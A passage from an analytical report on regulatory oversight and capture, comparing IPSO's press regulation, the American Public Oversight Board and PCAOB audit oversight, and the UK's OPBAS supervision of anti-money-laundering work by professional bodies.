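The third step puts the burden of evidence on the complainant. In August 2017 *The Times* ran a story about a child whom the London borough of Tower Hamlets had placed with Muslim foster carers. More than 250 people sent IPSO substantive complaints that the story was inaccurate. IPSO considered none of them, although it did handle a complaint from the council about a follow-up article. It said the alleged inaccuracies would be difficult to investigate without somebody in a position to know the facts.

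Two outside inquiries, one by BBC journalists, later looked into the story anyway. According to Ramsay and Barnett, both found that the newspaper had left out facts available to its reporter. For instance, the child's court-appointed guardian had reported that she was "well cared for", and all parties were content for her to move in with her grandmother, who was herself Muslim.

IPSO sometimes has a good reason to wait for the people affected to complain. In 2024 more than 1,000 people complained about a *Sun* headline on the death of a 14-year-old boy, and IPSO declined to investigate because none of them had the family's permission. An inquiry a bereaved family didn't ask for could hurt them again. But under this policy, conduct goes unexamined whenever the people it harmed are too distressed, or too wary of the newspaper, to come forward.

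The Editors' Code further limits which complaints IPSO can uphold. Its discrimination clause protects only individuals, so IPSO rejected every discrimination complaint about a 2015 *Sun* column that called migrants "cockroaches", because the column had not criticised anyone identifiable. IPSO's first chair, Sir Alan Moses, said the episode demonstrated "a certain impotence in regulation". Between October 2014 and December 2018, IPSO received 16,317 complaints that cited the clause and upheld two. IPSO cannot rewrite the clause, because the Code belongs to a committee of the funding company, and publishers hold 10 of the committee's 15 seats. Conduct that the Code doesn't cover is not a breach, so it cannot count towards a finding of systemic breach, however often it recurs.

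Settlement is the fourth step. IPSO investigated 307 complaints in 2024. Publishers settled 134 directly with the complainant, IPSO mediated 31, and one ended with what IPSO calls a satisfactory remedy. In these 166 cases, more than half of the total, IPSO did not decide whether the publisher had broken the Code. Many complainants probably preferred a quick correction to a ruling months later. But a newspaper that settles eight of ten justified complaints will have only two breaches on its record.

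IPSO has few other ways to learn about the missing eight. Its members don't record the breaches that their own complaints departments find, an omission that a review of IPSO had already criticised in 2016. The annual statements they send to IPSO summarise only the breaches that IPSO has upheld. Regulation 53 allows an investigation when one of these statements reveals a worrying pattern, but IPSO is unlikely to find anything in them that it doesn't know.

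The records show that settlements leave no finding. Publishers therefore have an incentive to settle, but the records don't establish that they do so to avoid findings. Hacked Off, which campaigns for tighter press regulation, argues in a post republished by Inforrm that many complainants accept token remedies out of exhaustion, but it gives no figures.

The last step is to measure success by cases closed. In its annual reports, IPSO emphasises how fast it works and how many complainants got a good result. In 2024 it concluded over 75 per cent of its investigated complaints within six months. Its member publishers also voted to approve a rule change, so IPSO no longer has to write an individual letter to everyone whose complaint it rejects. IPSO said this would free staff for complaints that might reveal a breach, and it probably will. But it will probably also make rejections harder to understand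 or challenge, as the Press Recognition Panel fears.

A standards investigation would do badly on all these measures because it would be slow and expensive and might not satisfy any individual complainant. It is reasonable to suspect that the measures discourage investigations, but no published minute or memo shows IPSO's Board reasoning that way.

### Two readings of the same numbers

In May 2026 the panel published an updated review of IPSO's complaints process, with figures for three years. The percentages in the table are calculated from the panel's counts.

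| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld | Upheld as share of all | Upheld as share of investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 0.66% | 14.3% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 0.66% | 14.0% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 0.84% | 14.6% |

IPSO says that 68 per cent of its investigations in 2025 ended in a "favourable outcome for complainants", while the panel says that fewer than 4 per cent of complaints did. *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025*, published by the journalism trade title *Press Gazette* (itself an IPSO member), reports that IPSO upheld 53 complaints and recorded 193 as resolved. Those 246 favourable outcomes are 68 per cent of the 364 complaints IPSO investigated, but 3.9 per cent of all 6,284 complaints.

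IPSO's figure is the success rate for complaints it takes up, while the panel's covers everyone who writes in. IPSO's is more favourable partly because it counts every settlement as a success, however little the publisher gave.

IPSO also reported 555 investigations for 2025, an apparent rise of 81 per cent in a year. The panel noticed that 191 of these were "not lead" complaints, which earlier totals had left out. When many people complain about one article, IPSO picks a lead complaint and makes no separate ruling on the others. Without the 191, the rise is 19 per cent and the total is the same as in 2023. The 68 per cent figure also excludes them, and including them would reduce the favourable share to 44 per cent.

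Most complaints to IPSO fail long before they reach its Complaints Committee, but complainants who get a ruling do fairly well. IPSO ruled on 115 investigated complaints in each of the last two years, upholding 37 per cent in 2024 and 46 per cent in 2025, so the committee doesn't simply side with publishers.

The main dispute is whether the complaints that fail deserve to, and the total number of complaints is a poor guide to that. Of the 6,217 complaints that IPSO did not investigate in 2024, 185 were about publications it doesn't regulate, 140 arrived too late, and complainants dropped 804. IPSO rejected 3,840 because it saw no possible breach of the Code. That group matters most because those rejections depend on IPSO's own judgement. Hacked Off says it has seen strong complaints among the 3,785 that IPSO dismissed at the first stage in 2025. Somebody independent would have to reread a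 random sample of the rejections to find out how common strong complaints are.

Mass campaigns distort the total even more. In December 2022 IPSO received 25,100 complaints about a *Sun* column on the Duchess of Sussex, out of 38,658 for the whole year. It upheld a complaint from two representative groups, finding that the column discriminated on grounds of sex. A crude count would record this, one of IPSO's firmest decisions, as one success among 25,100 complaints.

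A bigger campaign followed in 2026, over coverage of Misan Harriman, then chair of the Southbank Centre, a London arts venue. IPSO had received 25,000 complaints when it reported the matter to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, according to Press Gazette's *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over 'AI-generated' Misan Harriman complaints*. Press Gazette's *Misan Harriman coverage* reports that the number later passed 100,000, with most or all of the complaints coming from people who had filled in a form on a campaign website. IPSO says it doesn't respond to AI-generated queries. It did rule on Harriman's own complaints, clearing *The Times* and the *Daily Mail* and finding the *Express* website in breach. If IPSO counted all 100,000 and its other figures were the same as in 2025, the share of complaints it upheld would fall to about 0.05 per cent, even though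 it had behaved no differently.

To try to remove some of this noise, the panel's January 2024 review left out complaints from third parties and those clearly outside IPSO's scope. It found that IPSO had investigated 3.82 per cent of the rest between 2018 and 2022 and upheld 0.56 per cent. The rate is still very low, but that could also be because the press behaves well and many of its critics are mistaken. The absence of any standards investigation or fine is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts complaints.

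The panel is a critic with a stake in the outcome. It released the January 2024 review while Parliament was debating the repeal of section 40, and its chair, Kathryn Cearns, used the findings to argue against repeal. That May, in another release headed *New report* (2024), she blamed "IPSO's regulatory capture by its publishers" for leaving the public almost completely unprotected. But her counts come from IPSO's own data, and *Press Gazette* gives matching figures for 2025, so the two sides disagree mainly about how to interpret the numbers.

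### IPSO's defence

IPSO resists recognition because it fears political influence over the press. It says its model is free of government involvement and that the commercial contracts binding its members reinforce its independence. It points out that publishers obey rulings they dislike. In 2024, IPSO found that *The Spectator*'s website had discriminated against the writer Juno Dawson by calling her "a man who claims to be a woman". The magazine complied with the ruling despite widespread criticism of it.

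IPSO also cites two outside reviews. The Pilling Review of 2016 called it a new regulator that showed "early achievement, promise and commitment". In 2023 Sir Bill Jeffrey, formerly the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, concluded that it was "well-led and managed" and operating independently. He made 29 recommendations, and IPSO says it has carried out many of them. He left other matters, including possible new sanctions for publishers that break the Code, for IPSO's Board to discuss further.

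Jeffrey's endorsement deserves weight, since he had no obvious reason to flatter anyone. But IPSO appointed him and could decide which of his recommendations to accept. Recognition would have given IPSO no say over who reviewed it or which recommendations it had to follow.

Much of IPSO's work is meant to prevent harm before anybody complains. In 2024 it trained 339 journalists and 527 students. Since 2018 it has run a compulsory arbitration scheme for national newspapers, which offers people a cheaper alternative to court. It also runs a 24-hour helpline for people who feel harassed by reporters. If a caller doesn't want journalists to approach them, IPSO can send publishers and broadcasters a privacy notice saying so, though this doesn't stop newspapers from writing about the person. IPSO issued 538 of these notices in its first ten years and 45 more in 2025, according to a Journalism.co.uk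 article, *IPSO Annual Report*.

In 2024, IPSO upheld no complaints about a newspaper making contact after a notice. IPSO calls this a clear sign that the scheme works. It may well be right, and the helpline benefits callers in ways that the number of upheld complaints doesn't measure. But that number is weaker evidence than IPSO suggests, because a complaint about an ignored notice has to get through the same process as any other.

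### The investigation IPSO decided against

IPSO's best evidence that it does more than handle complaints is its work with the *Jewish Chronicle*, a weekly newspaper. IPSO says in *IPSO statement on editorial practices at the Jewish Chronicle*, published by InPublishing, that it noticed a pattern of upheld complaints against the paper in 2019. It began meeting senior staff, watched the complaints closely and required all editorial staff to attend training in 2021. In 2023 the paper hired a managing editor to deal with complaints, and in 2024 IPSO upheld none against it.

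In September 2024, the Israeli and British press alleged that the paper had published fabricated articles about the war in Gaza. A freelance journalist had written them, relying heavily on unnamed Israeli security sources. The paper removed the articles and apologised. It told IPSO that it had published them without the usual checks because of unexpected staff absences.

IPSO's Board considered the case at several meetings between October 2024 and March 2025. It could open a formal standards investigation, with an outside panel of experts, or supervise the paper's own reforms. It chose to supervise, for five reasons: the paper had improved its record, it had acted quickly, IPSO already understood what had happened, the paper had made changes and was open to more, and its new leadership was committed to better standards. IPSO promised to keep monitoring the paper, with regular reports to the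 Board.

None of the five reasons is that the breaches fell short of "serious and systemic". Allegedly fabricated war reporting is serious, and concerns going back to 2019 look at least partly systemic, so the case may have met even the stricter test. The Board seems to have decided it didn't need an investigation because the publisher was cooperating. This suggests that IPSO's preference for persuasion explains more of its record than its critics claim, and the wording of the rule less.

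Persuasion can be good regulation, but it works best when firms believe the regulator might eventually go further. After twelve years, IPSO's members have reason to believe it won't. An investigation would also have given readers an outside panel's account of how the articles got into print. Instead, they have IPSO's summary, which relies heavily on what the paper told it.

Another test came in 2026, when IPSO upheld a complaint from the mental health charity Mind about a headline on the *Express* website. The headline claimed that a man who went on to kill three people had been allowed to go free "because he was black". It was the fifth *Express* online headline IPSO had found in breach that year, according to Press Gazette's *Express website rapped over headline claiming killer was freed 'because he was black'*. Five misleading headlines on one site in less than a year look systemic, and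 a false claim about race and a triple killing looks serious. Yet by mid-October 2026 no standards investigation or fine had come to light, and IPSO was still ruling on complaints one at a time. The most recent was one that the former BBC newsreader Huw Edwards lost against the *Daily Mail*, according to Tobitt's (2026) *Huw Edwards loses Daily Mail complaint and bemoans IPSO 'travesty'*.

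## The Public Oversight Board and American auditors, 1977 to 2002

In 1977 American auditors agreed to let an outside panel, the Public Oversight Board, audit them, something IPSO has never done. For 25 years the board's staff could read files, sit in on meetings and publish what they found. In January 2002 the board voted to dissolve itself because it believed it could no longer do its job.

An auditor checks a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays for the audit. Federal law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces that law. For decades the SEC left supervision of auditors largely to their trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

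### A panel instead of a law

In the 1970s the Penn Central railway went bankrupt, and congressional hearings revealed that American companies had secretly bribed foreign officials. Senator Lee Metcalf held further hearings in 1977 on whether the government should regulate auditors. As an alternative, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created the SEC Practice Section, a self-regulator for firms that audited public companies, and the Public Oversight Board to oversee it. By 2001 the Practice Section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

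The board had five members. It appointed its own members, chair and staff and, on paper, set its own budget. Its first chair was John J. McCloy, a former American high commissioner for Germany, and later members included a former defence secretary and several former heads of large companies. Some members had worked in the profession. The last chair, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for ten years before he ran the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

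John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant in 1977, doubted that a part-time board could replace regulation by law. He also predicted that people would see reviews of one firm by another as "mutual back scratching". Bowsher told the Senate Banking Committee in March 2002 that such warnings had proved right.

Unlike the Press Recognition Panel, the board could not grant or withdraw recognition. Firms did benefit from belonging to the Practice Section, because the Institute required members who audited public companies to work for a firm that belonged, but the Institute controlled that benefit. If the board lost confidence in the self-regulator, it could say so publicly or resign.

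### How one firm examined another

Every three years, each member firm had to hire another accounting firm to review it. The reviewers studied the firm's system of quality control, the policies and checks meant to make its audits reliable. They then visited some of its offices, read the working papers from a sample of audits, and interviewed staff to find out whether people followed the system. They presented their findings to the firm's senior managers.

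The reviewers' report could be unmodified (a clean opinion), modified or adverse, and often came with a letter listing faults. The Practice Section's Peer Review Committee, made up of volunteer accountants, decided whether to accept the report and whether the firm had to do anything further. The report then went into a public file.

A clean opinion meant only that the firm's system gave reasonable assurance of good work, not that any particular audit was sound. Reviewers normally left out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit or an investigation, which were the ones most likely to have gone badly wrong. Firms feared that investors suing them would obtain the reviewers' notes. The risk was real, because no law protected the documents, but leaving out these audits created a large gap in the evidence.

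Reviewers also had a reason to be lenient. The law professor Joel Seligman told the Senate that a firm would be tempted to go easy on a competitor that might later review it. The temptation must have been greatest among the "Big Five" (Andersen, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), which had few others of their size to choose from. All three Big Five reviews described in the final report ended in clean opinions. One was of PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2000, the year the SEC announced that an internal investigation at the firm had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditor independence, which bar auditors from, for example, owning shares in a company they audit. The firm may have repaired its system by the time the reviewers arrived, but few members of the public would have expected a clean opinion.

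At least one review was critical. PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards at KPMG, according to a newspaper story relayed by CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The SEC reportedly wrote in a letter that the findings were the worst from a large firm's review in 15 years. The SEC thought five of the audits should have been declared invalid because KPMG had conflicts of interest with the clients.

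By 2002 Bowsher wanted to abolish peer review for the big firms, but he still credited it with substantial improvements in its early years. A first outside inspection probably finds many faults that are easy to fix and cause little embarrassment. It is less clear that peer review could correct faults that were profitable.

### What the board could do about a poor review

The board could see far more than the Press Recognition Panel can see of IPSO. Its staff checked at least part of every review. In the 2000–2001 cycle of 368 reviews, they visited 48 smaller firms while the reviewers were at work, went through all the working papers for another 99, and read the report and selected papers for 221. They followed the reviews of the largest firms from planning to the final meeting.

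They could question the reviewers, suggest changes to a report and argue their case before the Peer Review Committee. But the committee made the decision, and its remedies were mostly mild. In the year to June 2001 it imposed 103 major corrective actions. Of these, 38 required someone to oversee the firm's internal monitoring, 21 required extra training, and only one brought forward a firm's next review.

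Expulsion from the Practice Section was the most severe penalty. The final report records one case, that of the firm Harold Y. Spector, CPA, which received an adverse report in 1999 and then failed to take the remedial steps it had agreed to. A hearing panel expelled it in December 2001. Even expulsion did not take away anyone's licence to practise, because only the states could do that.

The Panel on Audit Effectiveness, an expert group that the board had set up at the SEC's request, reported in 2000 that the quality-control standards were so general that firms with weak practices could still get clean peer-review opinions. It also wanted reviewers to treat the board, rather than the firm that had hired them, as their client. According to the GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), the Institute refused on the ground that the Peer Review Committee ran the programme. Reviewers did start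 addressing their reports to the committee as well as the firm, but in some reviews they still discussed a draft with the firm before the board had seen it.

A separate committee reviewed lawsuits alleging a failed audit. It worked from public documents and interviews with representatives of the firm, never met the people who had done the audit, and only occasionally read their working papers. If it suspected an individual of poor work, it could refer the case to the Institute's ethics division, which usually waited two or three years for the litigation to end before investigating. From 2001, firms had to act in the meantime by dismissing the partner concerned, taking them off public company audits or supervising them more closely. This was a sensible change, although the firm chose which of the three to do.

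The SEC oversaw the board and could read its files and those of the reviewers. It had sometimes said in its annual report whether peer review worked, but stopped doing so in 2000. SEC staff wrote a report concluding that reviews of the Big Five often contained major mistakes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed by CNN/Money (2002). The SEC reportedly abandoned the report after Harvey Pitt became its chair in August 2001. If the story is right, the SEC, as the third tier of oversight, had found the weakness in the second tier and did not make it public.

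### The reviews the firms would not pay for

Member firms financed the board through their dues to the Practice Section. For two decades this caused no open crisis, and the board later described the profession as responsive in those years. By the late 1990s, however, the big firms were earning large fees from consulting for the companies they audited. The SEC worried that auditors would hesitate to challenge such valuable clients.

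In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, asked the board to carry out special reviews of whether firms were obeying the independence rules. The board agreed, and two weeks later the news about PricewaterhouseCoopers made the request look urgent. The board began preparing the reviews and met the firms to discuss them.

On 3 May 2000 the Practice Section told the board that it would not pay for the reviews, and they stopped. Melvin Laird, the former defence secretary, called it "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the board. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chair, questioned whether the profession was committed to self-regulation.

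Public criticism had some effect. In June the Big Five agreed with the SEC that the board could do narrower reviews. The board started planning them that November, asked the firms for documents in July 2001, and tried to negotiate a confidentiality agreement. By the middle of January 2002 it had neither the agreement nor the documents. The firms were worried about lawsuits, as they had been in peer review, and a law protecting the documents might have removed that worry. But a firm that only wanted to avoid the review would have behaved the same way, and the board had no power to force anyone to hand over documents.

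The board was also seeking a formal charter, which took more than a year to negotiate. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness had said that the board must have sole control of its budget and that the profession must pay for it. The charter took effect in February 2001, but it capped the budget at $5.2 million a year unless the Practice Section and the Institute agreed to more. The former SEC chief accountant told the GAO that one or more of the big firms had been reluctant to pay for independence reviews, and that Levitt saw the cap as a way to get the firms to sign.

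The cap was not especially tight, at more than 50 per cent above the board's recurring spending, although in 2000 the budget, including special studies, came within about $700,000 of it. It mattered most for unexpected investigations, because the board would have to ask the profession for extra money when it found something to investigate. The board and the panel were reassured by the belief that the Practice Section would not want a public quarrel over funding. But the Practice Section had already had one in May 2000 and had stopped the reviews anyway.

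These events come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the record of British press regulation. The industry acted deliberately, on a known date, and stopped an inquiry that the SEC had asked for in the public interest. But the industry was not united, since some of the Big Five supported the board. The firms also prevented the board from acting on its opinions rather than changing those opinions, which grew more hostile to them. An overseer can think independently and still be useless if the industry controls its money and its access to evidence.

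### Andersen passes

In the autumn of 2001 Deloitte was finishing its triennial review of Arthur Andersen. Less than a week before the final meeting, the energy company Enron, one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would correct more than four years of accounts. In December Enron filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

Deloitte decided to extend its review, and Andersen also asked it to. The reviewers added a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had been mainly responsible for auditing Enron but was not in the original selection. They examined Andersen's guidance and training on the matters behind Enron's corrections, including special purpose entities, the separate companies Enron used to keep debts off its own books. They also tested how auditors in Houston and three other offices handled these matters.

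They did not look at the Enron audits, because investors had begun to sue Andersen over them.

Deloitte gave Andersen a clean opinion after reviewing 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Andersen called the exercise the most extensive peer review in its history. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte also found faults, including poor documentation on some audits and weaknesses in Andersen's communication with clients' audit committees.

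The board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, visited most of the offices that Deloitte examined, and attended the final meetings. They agreed with the clean opinion. This is evidence against blaming the board's failures only on money and missing documents, because here it had plenty of access and raised no public objection. It might be an example of what Kwak calls cultural capture, since experienced auditors were judging other auditors by the profession's own standards. But the opinion could also have been correct about the firm's system. A firm can have decent manuals and training and still give way to one very lucrative client. Peer review had little chance of detecting that, and outsiders could easily mistake a clean opinion on the system for reassurance about Enron.

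In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

### The board resigns

After Enron fell, Pitt began negotiating a new system of regulation with the Institute and the heads of the Big Five. Bowsher heard about the talks on 4 December 2001, at a dinner the board was hosting, and asked to take part. The Institute's president, Barry Melancon, assured him that the board would have its say. On 17 January 2002, a few hours before Pitt announced the plan, Melancon telephoned to say that the board had no place in it.

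Three days later the board voted unanimously to close. Bowsher (2002) wrote to Pitt that the members had decided reluctantly and felt they had no other recourse. The final report gives Pitt's private talks as the trigger, and the funding refusal, the slow charter negotiations and the stalled independence reviews as contributing reasons. The members thought that if they stayed, the public would believe somebody was still overseeing the auditors. They compared themselves to an auditor who resigns from a client over a fundamental disagreement. The board ceased to exist on 1 May.

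Pitt argued that the board could not be objective while the Institute paid for it, CFO reported, though he had not decided how to fund its replacement. The board's supporters could answer that Pitt himself, as the SEC's chair, had just negotiated with the industry in private. Pitt had represented accounting firms as a lawyer, and the Columbia law professor John Coffee complained that the industry was designing its own regulation with "its former lawyer". By July the SEC was citing the board's "ineffectiveness" among its reasons for proposing new rules in the Federal Register (2002).

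The two sides therefore agreed about the money. The board's parting proposal was for Congress to create a new regulator, funded by public companies, with its own inspectors and the power to compel evidence. Its members now wanted to take the self-regulator's main jobs away from the profession, rather than put a better panel above the self-regulator.

### What Congress put in its place

Congress did much of what they asked. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* notes that the Act describes the board as a non-profit corporation that lasts until Congress dissolves it. *Senate Report 107-205* sets out separate sections of the legislation on discipline, SEC oversight and funding, three areas where the old system had failed.

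| | Public Oversight Board | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Accounting firms, through dues | Mainly public companies, through a compulsory levy |
| Who examines large firms | A rival firm | The PCAOB's own inspectors, every year |
| Audits under litigation | Normally excluded | Inspectors may examine them |
| Access to evidence | Depended on cooperation | Firms must produce documents and testimony |
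| Penalties | None of its own | Fines, suspensions and bans from auditing public companies |

Firms that audit 100 or fewer public companies are inspected at least every three years. The Act also shields inspection documents from use in lawsuits, which resolves the objection that had stalled the reviews of 2001. However, the PCAOB publishes inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality control system only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year.

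The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and must approve its budget and rules, much as it supervises the stockbrokers' self-regulator. At most two of the five members may be accountants. The PCAOB therefore regulates firms under an agency's supervision and is no longer a recognition panel in any sense. Its record can show whether independent funding and inspection help, but not whether a second tier of oversight can correct a weak self-regulator.

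The new arrangement started badly. The SEC voted on the first members on 25 October 2002 and was still vetting them when the GAO examined their selection for *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002), which called for a better process.

### Whether capture ended

The PCAOB's inspectors have often found that auditors gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Their main measure is the share of inspected audits with this failing, which PCAOB staff put at 40 per cent for 2022, 46 per cent for 2023 and 39 per cent for 2024. For the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024.

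These figures don't mean that two-fifths of company accounts are wrong. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and an auditor can skip a test on accounts that turn out to be accurate. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the old clean opinions, which judged a firm's whole system. However, an inspector controlled by the firms would be unlikely to publish such numbers, so they are evidence against capture. Auditing still has serious gaps after two decades of inspection, and companies continue to pay their own auditors, which Sarbanes-Oxley did not change.

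The firms cared about these inspection results, and some people at KPMG cheated to improve theirs. After doing badly in inspections, KPMG hired Brian Sweet in 2015 from the PCAOB, where he had worked on them. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. Later lists came through Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB employee who moved to KPMG, and Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the working papers before the inspectors arrived.

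In 2017, a KPMG partner who had received advance warning of an inspection reported the scheme, and the firm told the authorities. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 to settle with the SEC, which had also found that the firm's auditors cheated on internal training exams.

The levy could not prevent this, because KPMG gained access through inspectors' careers. Inspectors need to understand auditing, and the big firms employ most of the people who do and pay them well. Surprise inspections also depend on keeping the list of planned inspections secret. But the case does not amount to capture of the PCAOB as a whole. Nobody has shown that KPMG changed the PCAOB's policies or softened its standards, and the firm would not have needed stolen lists if it could have influenced the inspectors openly.

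Political control has proved the more lasting weakness. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down PCAOB members' protection against dismissal, so the SEC can now remove them at will. It replaced the entire board after the KPMG affair and removed the chair in 2021, after a change of president. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC and ended the levy. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan broke the rules for such bills, and senators left it out. In July 2025 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, had Erica Williams step down as PCAOB chair. In January 2026 the SEC named her successor and three other new members.

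Auditors can no longer stop an investigation by withholding their dues, as they did in May 2000. A firm that wants gentler inspections now has to persuade the SEC or Congress, which is harder to do quietly. Because the SEC and Congress have this influence, how strictly the PCAOB inspects auditors can change with each election.

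## The supervisor of professional bodies against money laundering in the United Kingdom

The British government created the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) in January 2018 to oversee the lawyers' and accountants' associations that enforce money-laundering rules on their own members. Unlike the Public Oversight Board, which had to bargain with American accounting firms for documents and money, OPBAS had a legal right to information and was funded by a compulsory levy. In October 2025, the government decided to take enforcement of these rules away from the associations.

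### Why associations police their members

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look legitimate, and criminals rarely do it without professional help. RUSI's *Same Risk, Different Letterhead* (2026), a commentary from a London defence and security think tank, gives the example of a sanctioned oligarch's London house changing hands through an offshore company. A formation agent registers the company, a solicitor transfers the house and an accountant keeps the books. British law requires firms that do this work to check who their clients are, assess the risk of laundering and report suspicions.

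The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, appoints a supervisor for every business the anti-money-laundering rules cover. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks, and 22 professional bodies supervise most lawyers and accountants. These bodies range from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales to the Faculty Office of the Archbishop of Canterbury, which regulates notaries. HMRC, the tax authority, supervises the rest.

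The professional bodies already vetted and disciplined their members and understood their work, including the legal privilege that protects what clients tell their lawyers. They supervise about 41,400 firms and practitioners with the equivalent of 213 full-time staff and £15 million a year (OPBAS, 2026).

But many of these bodies also represent their members and depend on their subscriptions, so a body that fines a firm is penalising a source of its own income. The pressure to be lenient is probably greatest in accountancy, where 13 bodies supervise firms and a firm that dislikes one may be able to join another. HM Treasury's *Post-implementation review of the Oversight of Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering* (2022) reports that 12 of the 13 accountancy bodies (92 per cent) expressed concern about retaining members when OPBAS first assessed them. Across accountancy and law, 86 per cent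 of bodies preferred to offer support rather than issue penalties.

To limit the conflict, Regulation 49 of the Money Laundering Regulations requires a professional body to supervise independently of its other functions and to give the work adequate resources. Three legal bodies have gone further and delegated regulation to separate organisations. For example, the Law Society represents solicitors, while the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) supervises them.

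### What OPBAS can see and do

A national risk assessment in 2015 found supervision inconsistent, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, was due to evaluate the United Kingdom in 2018. Some professional bodies saw no need for an overseer. The Institute of Financial Accountants, one of the smaller ones, complained that the Treasury had provided no evidence "either verbally or in writing" that supervisors were falling short (IFA, 2017).

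The government put the Office for Professional Body Anti-Money Laundering Supervision (OPBAS) inside the Financial Conduct Authority. OPBAS supervises the professional bodies, not individual lawyers or accountants. It judges each body against the OPBAS sourcebook, a published guide to the standards expected in eight areas: governance, risk assessment, supervision, information sharing, guidance to members, staff training, enforcement and record keeping. Unlike a newspaper regulator, which can avoid review by not applying for recognition, a professional body must undergo this audit.

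OPBAS can require a body to hand over information and direct it to make changes. If that fails, it can publicly censure the body or recommend that the Treasury remove it from the list of approved supervisors, which amounts to withdrawing recognition. OPBAS told the Treasury that these last two tools were limited. It had few options between telling a body to improve and trying to remove it, and for years it used neither.

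The professional bodies that OPBAS supervises fund it entirely, through a compulsory levy. In 2022 a body supervising up to 6,000 people paid a flat £5,000, and a larger one paid extra for each person above that number. The government had expected OPBAS to cost about £2 million a year. Because the levy is compulsory, the bodies cannot stop an inquiry by refusing to fund it, as the American firms did in 2000. OPBAS has criticised the bodies in its reports.

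Its assessments are also fairly thorough. In its latest round, staff read an average of about 875 pages and spent about 120 hours on analysis for each of the six bodies. They look at samples of a body's files on its own members, which can reveal leniency that a policy document would not.

In one case, OPBAS found that a professional body's technology supplier had links to the body's senior managers, and that the body's conflict-of-interest records did not clearly show these links. OPBAS alleged no wrongdoing but ordered the body to produce the missing information. The body then said it would drop the supplier.

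### From written rules to results

In its first report, in 2019, OPBAS found that 80 per cent of the professional bodies lacked proper governance for their anti-money-laundering supervision. About 91 per cent did not fully apply a risk-based approach, in which a body concentrates supervision on the members most exposed to laundering. Almost a quarter did no supervision.

A year later, every body met the governance requirements and supervised its members, and only 14 per cent lacked a risk-based approach. However, 41 per cent had taken no enforcement action over money laundering, according to the FCA's *OPBAS publishes report progress and themes 2019*.

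Until then, OPBAS had mainly checked whether the bodies had the right policies, committees and documents. For its third report, in 2021, it asked whether these worked.

| Area | In place, 2019 report | In place, 2020 report | Effective, 2021 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear responsibility for supervision | 56% | 100% | 61% |
| Risk-based approach | 9% | 86% | 19% |
| Supervision (proactive in 2019 and 2020; use of a broad range of tools in 2021) | 10% | 86% | 52% |
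| Separation of supervision from advocacy | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | 67% |

To pass the test in 2021, a professional body had to show that its approach directed its work to its riskiest members, whereas in 2020 it could pass by taking risk into account in its approach. Fewer than one in five of the bodies assessed met this stricter test. A third had still not effectively separated supervision from representing members, four years after Regulation 49 required it.

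The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption argued in *UK's ongoing weak link in the fight against dirty money* that the new method had revealed a wide gap between following the rules and having a system that works. The fall from 86 to 19 per cent suggests that most of the improvement recorded in 2020 was in following the rules rather than in how well supervision worked. It does not mean that supervision got worse in a year.

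Since then OPBAS has rated each body it assesses in each area. A body is "effective" if it achieves the intended outcomes consistently, "largely effective" if it does so frequently, "partially effective" if it does so only occasionally, and "ineffective" if it does so little or not at all. OPBAS's *Anti-Money Laundering Supervision by the Legal and Accountancy Professional Body Supervisors* (2023) covered nine bodies, though not in every area. This table counts the bodies rated effective or largely effective in each round since.

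| Area | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 3 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Risk-based approach | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Supervision | 3 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Information sharing | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Enforcement | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 6 |

OPBAS rated the bodies highest on governance, which a body can improve largely by reorganising itself. None of the 95 ratings it gave in the other four areas over the three rounds was an unqualified "effective".

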